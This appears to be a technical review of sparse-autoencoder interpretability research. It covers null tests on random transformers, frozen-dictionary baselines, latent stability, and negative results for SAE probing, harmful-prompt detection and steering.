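Scoring only selected latents can similarly make a method look better than it is. Valentin and colleagues scored only the 100 latents with the highest variance in each vision dictionary. DB-KSVD's score on DINOv2-B stayed between 0.802 and 0.804 at every L0, and they found that the explanations described nearly the same groups of images each time. The score apparently reflected the most prominent visual themes in DINOv2, which any reasonable dictionary would find, and not the thousands of less prominent latents where dictionaries are more likely to differ.

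Two SAEs can also have the same average interpretability score but learn quite different features. By Mendoza-Smith's measure of overlap in activity, 68% of the latents in one ordinary SAE had no close counterpart in another that differed only in its random seed.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. The two models that rated coherence for Mendoza-Smith had a rank correlation of 0.74, so they broadly agreed but would have ordered many latents differently. A weak judge can describe a latent for a single word but may give a low score to one for an abstract idea because it can't put the idea into words. If better codes produce more abstract features, scores could fall even as the features improve. Repeating the comparison with a stronger judge would help to test this. Even a strong judge's scores are limited evidence, though, because latents from untrained networks can also score highly.

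## Tests on random networks and random dictionaries

An untrained network has learned nothing, so if its SAE latents score well, the score must come from the text, the network's architecture or the scoring procedure. If latents from a trained network score no higher, a high score alone can't show that an SAE found learned features. The untrained network serves as a null model, a comparison case without learned features. Better codes need the same comparison because a solver might raise the auto-interpretability score just as much on an untrained network, and the gain would then not be evidence of what the trained one learned.

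*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon. A researcher computes a score on the trained network, applies the same method to B randomised networks, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

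If none of 19 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. With only one random network, p can't be lower than 0.5. Most of the experiments below compare a trained network with one or a few random ones, so they are demonstrations, not formal tests.

The paper also claims that randomising all the weights rules out dead-salmon artefacts. This is too strong, because the test only limits how often a random network would pass by chance. A low p-value shows that training changed the score, but the explanation could still be wrong.

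### Random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on five variants each of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Variant | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
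| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random | Random |
| Step-0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Learned |

An embedding is the vector that represents a token when it enters the network. In the re-randomised variants, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced.

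Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, or 262,144 for the largest model. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B explained the latents and then judged marked examples by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

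On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained network and the three random variants overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. Detection scoring gave similar results. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's, but did much worse on the noise control. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

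The procedure doesn't give high scores to everything, since the latents from the noise control were impossible to describe. That control keeps all the learned weights, but a word has no consistent vector. In the random networks, at most the embeddings are learned, but each word keeps its own vector, which was enough for high scores.

Heap and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with a billion training tokens and with other dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and found the same pattern. In one of these checks, on the one-billion-parameter model, the SAEs had only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token. Explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse, but the auto-interpretability scores stayed close to those of the standard SAEs. Since a large loss of accuracy hardly affected the scores, a modest gain from a solver might not affect them either.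 The scores are sensitive to some failures, since they fell sharply in the later layers when the SAEs had trained on only a million tokens.

### Latents for single words

The latents from random networks scored well mostly because they were simple. In the step-0 variant, one latent was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. In a re-randomised network, another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A judge can predict when such a latent is active by looking for the word, without understanding the sentence.

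To measure this, Heap and colleagues added up each latent's activation on every distinct token in its strongest examples and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token v. The entropy H is zero if the latent responds to only one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained networks, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth.

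Entropy is more informative when combined with the score. Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, because the noise control's latents had consistently high entropy but responded to nothing in particular. An average over all latents hides a difference between the random and trained networks. In the random networks, latents that responded to many different tokens tended to have low scores. The trained network also had some latents with both high entropy and high scores, which means the judge could describe what very different tokens had in common.

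Auto-interpretability scores may also understate how interpretable the trained network is. Heap and colleagues published two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model. The ten from layers 0 to 16 have an average AUROC of 0.92, while the six from layers 20 to 28 average only 0.75. One of the late latents was easy to describe, since it was active on "Procter & Gamble" in all five examples, but the explainer described it as "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and it scored 0.71. Sixteen latents are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the scores of trained and random networks overlap partly because the explainer misses what is distinctive about the trained one.

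Other interpretability researchers reacted similarly in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter blamed the evaluation method and was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse in quality. Another pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to score, and that a latent for a token's position in the text, which SAEs find in trained networks, would not appear in a random one. Both commenters defend SAEs by conceding that the average score is a poor test of them. Heap and colleagues largely agree, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

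### Why random networks look sparse

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. Text may already be sparse, with few of its many possible concepts present at any point, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. Or the network may add sparse structure of its own.

Simple algebra supports the first hypothesis. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code for the text and D contains the directions of its features. If the layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W, the output is

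Wx = (WD)z

The code z hasn't changed, and WD now acts as the dictionary. The weights in W can be random, as long as they don't merge the features' directions. Real layers are also nonlinear, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions, the sparse structure remained visible after a random two-layer network.

To test the second hypothesis, Heap and colleagues generated activations from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. At the same explained variance, an SAE's codes were much sparser for the structured data than for the noise. This difference almost disappeared after both datasets had passed through a random two-layer network, whose outputs looked fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words, also became easier to code sparsely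 after passing through a random network.

The second hypothesis could explain good reconstruction, but it can't explain the interpretability scores by itself. A latent can be described in words only if it corresponds to something in the text, and sparse structure that a network adds to pure noise does not. This makes the first hypothesis the better explanation of the scores. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates.

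### Where trained and random networks differ

Some earlier comparisons did find differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, trained SAEs on a one-layer model with random weights and found many latents that each responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The remaining latents responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. Auto-interpretability scores also differed between this model and the trained one.

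The gap was also wider on the smallest Pythia model than on the largest. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to classify. The dictionary sizes are partly consistent with this. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the 70-million-parameter model had 32,768 latents, too few for one per token, while those for the largest model had five times as many latents as tokens. But the very small SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model also scored well, so dictionary size can't be the whole explanation.

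A 2024 study cited by Heap and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. Researchers working on chess look for properties of the position, such as a knight on a particular square, most of which the notation for a single move doesn't reveal. Heap and colleagues note that in language, rare words often correspond to rare concepts. A random network can pass on a word such as "serendipitous", though it can't work out the state of a chessboard. Tests in language should therefore use concepts that no single word reveals.

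Another approach is to check whether a latent reappears when the SAE is trained again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained an atom whose cosine similarity to the latent's own atom was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. When they repeated the procedure on a random GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although detection scores could still be high. Stability therefore distinguished the two networks, which auto-interpretability scores alone would not have done reliably.

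Single-token latents may again be the reason. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 latents, so each run on a random network may learn latents for a different subset of tokens. In the trained GPT-2, 39% of explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Better reconstruction didn't bring more stability. The table shows SAEs with 16,384 latents on the trained GPT-2, all with a similar L0.

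| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several sparsity levels. SAEs that reconstructed the activations better had fewer stable latents, which agrees with the earlier result that a multistep encoder had the lowest error and the least reproducible codes. This relationship doesn't always hold, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the most stable latents of many runs and trained them briefly, their explained variance was close to the usual level. Stability can also come from a shared bias, so the ReLU SAE's latents aren't necessarily the truest.

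Stability scores should be compared with those of random dictionaries, because two large random dictionaries contain some similar atoms by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited training, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between two runs' atoms is within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. Chance matches are unlikely to affect Gerasimov and colleagues' result much, because their threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, an atom's best match among 16,384 evenly spread random atoms has a similarity of only about 0.16.

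Drawing a new sample of text is a weaker check. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies it to scores for single weights, not SAE latents. In models with mostly zero weights, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples, compared with barely half in an ordinary pretrained model. The paper concludes that the ordinary model's interpretability is largely a property of the text sample. This check wouldn't flag the latents in Heap and colleagues' random networks, since a latent for "trainers" should score well on any sample of English.

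### Dictionaries with frozen parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and made part of the SAE random instead. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms are random and never change, but the encoder trains as usual.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the atoms.
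- In the soft-frozen decoder, the atoms start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The soft-frozen version is based on how one SAE trained. After 5% of the training steps, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its atoms had barely moved. The researchers suspect that SAEs reduce their loss mainly by slightly adjusting random atoms.

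The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
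| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

To test auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE and then classified 100 passages per latent, half of which activated the latent. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The abstract says that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability, probing and editing, but it uses the best baseline for each test. The soft-frozen decoder came close in interpretability and editing but scored 0.13 lower than the trained SAE on probing with five latents. The frozen decoder did better on probing but scored 0.17 lower than the trained SAE on editing. Across all layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent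 probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three runs each, the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that the methods are equal.

The editing results are less informative on the other layers tested. RAVEL averages its scores for changing the intended attribute and for leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing gets 0 for the first, 1 for the second and 0.5 overall. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline that collapsed and explained none of the variance scored 0.485, and the trained SAE scored 0.527. The trained SAE barely beats doing nothing there, so a baseline that comes close to it hasn't achieved much. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.728 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is a real success because it is well above 0.5.

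The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees, so it can add a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Its similarity to a chosen feature can therefore rise from about zero to 0.6, whereas the best chance match among 73,728 evenly spread random atoms is about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any atom being able to reach a given feature exactly is less than 10^-315, but a partial match can still make a latent useful.

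Both decoder baselines also let the encoder learn. Auto-interpretability depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so a score of 0.88 with constrained atoms doesn't show that latents can score well without learning. The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline here, and most of its latents scored poorly. Still, partial matches can't fully explain the results. When the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits a partial match to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the one-latent probing score to 0.637.

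The probing result is the most damaging for SAEs. The trained SAE's best latent scored 0.221 above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The frozen encoder's best latent scored 0.138 above it, about 60% as much, even though the encoder's activation patterns were random. Probing uses labelled examples to pick the best of 73,728 latents, and among so many, some will match a concept by luck. A method with more latents can therefore do better at one-latent probing without having learned better features.

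### Better codes on a random network

This concern applies to better codes because of the formula Wx = (WD)z. A solver that recovers z more accurately will give cleaner latents whether the weights in W are learned or random. It might even help more on a random network, where the features' directions may overlap less than in a trained one. A solver could thus raise the auto-interpretability score by describing the text better, without revealing anything new about the network.

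To separate the two effects, researchers would need four scores, all at the same L0.

| Network | SAE encoder | Near-optimal codes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | A | B |
| Random | C | D |

The gain from better codes on the trained network is B − A, and the part of that gain that depends on training is (B − A) − (D − C). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solver raises the trained network's score from 0.80 to 0.86. If the random network's score also rises by 0.06, from 0.78 to 0.84, the better codes have only described the text better. If the random network's score rises only to 0.79, then 0.05 of the trained network's gain depends on something it learned.

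Nobody appears to have run this test. There seems to be no published K-SVD run on a random transformer, and the OMP and FISTA experiments described earlier used synthetic data or trained networks. Valentin and colleagues compared DB-KSVD with SAEs on trained models, which gives A and B but not C or D. Heap and colleagues measured A and C with ordinary SAEs.

The cleanest version of the test trains an SAE on each network, keeps its dictionary and changes only how the codes are computed, so that a different dictionary can't cause the gain. A second version would let the solver learn its own dictionary. Both versions should score the same latents under both codes where possible, because the differences may be small. Chanin's noise threshold for the difference between two auto-interpretability runs is 0.016. For a difference between two such differences, the threshold would rise to about 0.023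 if the errors are independent, and would be higher still with fewer latents. The test would also need several random networks, including some that keep the trained embeddings, because those embeddings already contain learned information about words.

The average score shouldn't be the only outcome measured. If better codes reveal learned features, the trained network should gain latents that respond to many different tokens and still have accurate explanations, while the random network should mostly gain latents for single words. Measuring token entropy would reveal this difference even if average scores rose equally in both networks.

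In the frozen-decoder baseline, the encoder still learns when each latent should be active. A useful further test would keep the random dictionary but replace the encoder with OMP, leaving only random atoms and a fixed procedure for choosing among them. If these latents scored well on a trained network, their scores couldn't come from a learned dictionary or encoder.

The experiment would take little compute by current standards. DB-KSVD trains a small dictionary in minutes, the step-0 weights of the Pythia models are public, and Heap and colleagues needed about an hour per variant for all their work on the 160-million-parameter model.

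## Negative results on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders

Practical tasks test SAEs in a way that auto-interpretability scores can't, because an SAE has to outperform a method that doesn't use SAEs. In the comparisons published since early 2025, the simpler methods have usually performed better. More accurate codes could reverse these results only if poor codes caused them, and an SAE can underperform for at least four reasons.

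| Cause of the loss | What goes wrong | Would a more accurate code help? |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost in reconstruction | The concept lies in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct | Partly, because some of the error comes from the dictionary |
| Wrong or missing atoms | No atom matches the concept, or many atoms share it | Only if the atoms are retrained with the better codes |
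| Wrong codes for sound atoms | The right atom exists, but the encoder leaves it inactive or activates others | Yes |
| A baseline that needs no features | A simple method reads or controls the concept directly | No |

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues draw similar distinctions in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies. They add that approximating the best sparse code more closely doesn't show that the best code contains the intended features.

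A sparse code also can't contain more information about a concept than the activation it is computed from, whether an encoder or a solver computes it. It can only make that information easier to use, for example by letting a classifier learn from fewer examples or generalize better to unfamiliar data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that a solver's codes offer the second benefit, because a solver can separate features that a linear probe on raw activations mixes together.

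### Probing on 113 data sets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) looked for such benefits in 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents.

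Each probe received only the activation at the last token of the text. An SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on 16 or 128 latents, chosen by the same rule as in *SAEBench*. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The score was again the AUROC.

With this many tasks and methods, some SAE probes will beat the baselines by luck, and picking out those wins afterwards would make SAEs look useful. The researchers therefore used a "quiver of arrows" approach, which imitates someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added, and the difference in test scores shows what the SAE probes contributed.

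With up to 1,024 training examples and no added difficulties, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because SAEs have little to improve when the data set is large and clean. They then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
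| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

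The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because validation scores are misleading when labels are wrong or test texts differ from training texts. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes also brought no gain in the first three conditions, and the researchers didn't repeat the fourth.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes to the quiver gives the procedure more chances to choose one that did well on the validation data by luck. However, SAE probes also did worse on average than the baselines in direct comparisons.

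### How strong the baselines were

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations on a data set about biological weapons. They took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, so the SAE probe could use evidence from anywhere in the text. For the baseline, they took the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations, but single coordinates rarely correspond to a concept, so this baseline was weak.

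Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of data sets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes took the maximum over all tokens, but fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text, so most of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

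These percentages correspond to one, nine and four of the 46 data sets listed in the paper's detailed table, although the text mentions 60. The drop from nine to four is only five data sets.

In the same table, logistic regression on the raw activation at the last token scored at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 data sets, so a more accurate code could improve on it by at most 0.01 there. On the other 25, the last-token SAE probe with the higher L0 scored 0.025 lower on average than logistic regression, and higher on only one. A more accurate code would have to close this gap and then outperform logistic regression by enough to justify training an SAE.

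### Which causes the probing study tested

Kantamneni and colleagues looked most closely at the failures under distribution shift. They suspected that the SAE probes relied on irrelevant latents, so they had one language model describe the eight main latents for each of three tasks and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but this pruning failed on the third. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. The rankings weren't reliable either. On a task about the phrase "living room", the latent that scored best on the shifted texts had a description about laboratory equipment and came last in the ranking.

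The most relevant latent on that task was nearly perfect on English texts but scored only 0.64 on French ones. Of the translations tested, it responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The researchers conclude that the latent itself doesn't generalise.

This could be a problem with the atoms, if the dictionary has a separate atom for French living rooms or the model represents the phrase differently in French. It could also be a problem with the codes, if the French activation contains the English atom's direction but the encoder's threshold keeps the latent at zero. Recomputing the French codes with a solver and the same dictionary would help distinguish these cases, but Kantamneni and colleagues used only the SAE's own encoder.

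Some results suggest that sparse codes lose information. Across the 46 data sets in the table, last-token probes on an SAE with an L0 of 408 beat those on an SAE with an L0 of 68 on 31 data sets, lost on five and tied on ten, though the SAEs' different dictionaries may explain part of the difference. Using more latents in the probe also raised the score on almost every data set, so a few latents seldom captured the whole concept.

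The researchers also compared eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer ones did slightly better in probing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account, the two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, infer that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. This weakens the case for minimising that loss further. The comparison is weaker evidence about solvers, because all eight architectures compute their codes in a single step.

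The study therefore tested the role of the baselines thoroughly and information loss indirectly, but it didn't distinguish the effects of bad atoms from those of bad codes. Kantamneni and colleagues also admit that even the model's true features might help probes only slightly.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect whether a user was asking a chat version of Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. Many of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. The researchers also turned harmful text into harmless prompts, for example by asking only how many words it contained.

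They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included jailbreaks and harmless disguises that the probes hadn't seen. They expected SAE probes to do better on these prompts, because a probe with only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

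Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations to measure how much information the SAEs had lost. These probes can use any direction that remains in the reconstruction, rather than only a few latents. The table shows how much worse they performed than the probe trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Loss on familiar prompts | Loss on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
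| Original | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat data | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The researchers conclude that reconstruction discards relevant information. This is plausible, but a probe trained on reconstructions may instead choose a direction that works only for familiar prompts, even if a better one has survived. Applying the original probe to the reconstructions would test this. Even if the information is missing, the result doesn't show whether the atoms or the codes lost it.

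Smith and colleagues suggest four possible causes and suspect a mixture of them:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect SAE.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as the relevant concepts, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

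A better solver wouldn't help if harmful intent depends on many concepts at once, because a linear probe can combine them all while a sparse probe has to leave most of them out. It also couldn't supply missing directions, which require new atoms. Imprecise concepts could come from bad atoms, bad codes or both, so a better solver might help with those.

The experiments partly tested for missing atoms. The researchers added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data and, separately, reset some latents so they could learn something new. Neither change made a significant difference, although the measurements were noisy. Further training on chat data helped, but it changed both the dictionary and the encoder. The same team had replaced SAE encoders with a solver in 2024, but it kept the learned encoders in these experiments, so it did not test whether wrong codes were a cause.

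A solver also couldn't have shown much of an advantage here, because a linear probe already scores 0.999. At best, a perfect code would have tied with the probe, which needs far less computation. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. They decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, citing negative results from other groups as well as their own, but didn't conclude that SAEs are useless.

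### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes results from AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must bring a given concept into its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model both worked better than SAE steering. On a language-control benchmark cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, steering by adding the average difference between two sets of activations scored 84.5, while SAE steering scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

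A better code could do little about these results. The usual method changes the activation x to

x + α·m·d

where d is the chosen latent's atom, m is a typical strength, such as the latent's maximum activation, and α is a factor chosen by the researcher. The code for x doesn't appear in the formula. With the same dictionary, a solver could change which latent researchers choose and the value of m, but it couldn't change the direction they add. If that direction is wrong, they need a better dictionary.

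### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also more useful in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they measured auto-interpretability with the *SAEBench* procedure and steering with AxBench. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0.

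They then checked, for all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank coefficient is, apart from ties, the share of pairs where the two rankings agree minus the share where they disagree. It was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.42, so the two scores are probably related, but too weakly for one to replace the other.

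The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs.

| L0, approximately | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank coefficient | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each of these values is based on only 15 SAEs, and only the one for an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. Noise in the scores also makes a relationship look weaker than it is, and the final steering scores came from only five instructions per concept.

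Many latents hardly affect what the model writes, so Wang and colleagues next selected those with larger effects. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering only with latents that caused large changes raised the average score from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the language model. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. The average scores for the three models imply an improvement of only about 30%, so the higher figure probably averages the percentage gains of individual SAEs.

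After this selection, the rank coefficient was −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the most effective latents. But this coefficient measures how interpretability relates to the percentage gain from selection, not to the final steering score.

The result shows only that an SAE's interpretability doesn't predict how much selection will improve its steering score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selection doubles every SAE's score, raising a more interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.20. Both gain 100%, but the more interpretable SAE still scores twice as high. The interpretability score also describes the SAE as a whole, not the selected latents.

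The first coefficient alone shows that "more interpretable" and "more useful" are separate questions. The vision experiments described earlier also support this, since the dictionary with the higher auto-interpretability score was worse at single-latent probing. A solver that improved descriptions would therefore still need to be tested on practical tasks.

### Finding unknown concepts

SAEs have done better at discovering concepts that researchers haven't specified in advance than at probing and steering, where researchers name a concept and the method has to detect or produce it. Peng and colleagues argue that this difference explains much of the disagreement about whether SAEs are useful.

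One of their examples is a 2025 study of why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained an SAE on headline embeddings, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting of a language model, or the same procedure without the SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. The comparison with baselines makes this stronger evidence than an appealing example.

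Another study, from Anthropic, used a close relative of SAEs to investigate how a language model writes rhymes. After the model finished a line ending in "grab it", but before it began the next line, which would end in "rabbit", a latent for "rabbit" was active. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model. Other researchers have used SAEs to find differences between versions of a model, or to discover that human preference data sometimes favoured toxic answers.

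The negative studies also used latents to find flaws in data sets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and similar problems before training their probes, which helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to many ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical in a standard data set.

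Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same labelling problem with logistic regression. They also reproduced another of their discoveries, that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop, by checking which tokens in a large text collection most activated an ordinary probe. SAEs therefore weren't needed for either discovery, but existing descriptions of the latents made the work easier. Subhash and Josh add that an ordinary probe might miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important, whereas an SAE could list it separately.

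Unreliable latents do less harm when researchers use them to discover hypotheses than when they use them as detectors. If the latent for a type of headline misses a third of the examples, a detector based on it also misses them. A researcher who only wants the hypothesis can read the latent's description, label the headlines directly and test the idea without using the latent again. Peng and colleagues regard this check as the main reason for the difference.

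However, this check can expose a false hypothesis but can't reveal a concept that the SAE failed to suggest. Critics could also reply, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, that the most important problems, such as detecting deception or preventing harmful answers, involve known concepts.

SAEs have had some successes with known concepts too. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a system that removes information about language from text embeddings, so that a search finds passages with the same meaning in other languages. But these gains can depend heavily on the set-up. In one study of sentiment classification, the improvement was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known, and they see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers can reuse the same latents for many questions.

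More accurate codes probably matter less for discovering concepts than for detecting them, because a latent that is active on only some of the texts that contain a concept can still reveal it. They could help with concepts whose latents are otherwise too unreliable to be noticed.

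## Downstream tests of more accurate sparse coding

A code is computed from an activation, so it holds no more information about a concept than the activation does. This is the data-processing inequality, I(t; h) ≤ I(t; x), where t is the label, h is the code, x is the activation, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The best possible classifier on raw activations is at least as accurate as the best one on codes, because it can compute the code first.

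In practice, probes fall short of the best possible classifier because they are usually linear and trained on limited labelled data. A sparse code could therefore help in four ways. The dictionary is learned from many unlabelled activations, so a probe on codes might need fewer labelled examples. A single latent might isolate a concept. Classes that a linear probe can't separate in the original activations might be linearly separable in the codes. A probe on codes might also stay accurate when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

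The earlier example of three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows how a sparse code can turn a bent decision boundary into a straight one. Suppose at most two features are active and the label is whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. The boundary starts halfway along the first atom and runs parallel to the second atom on one side and to the third on the other, so it bends. A linear probe on the raw activations can only draw a straight line, whereas in the correct code the boundary is a single threshold on latent 1. However, the boundary would bend less if the atoms overlapped less, and a small neural network can learn the bend from raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues included such networks among their baselines.

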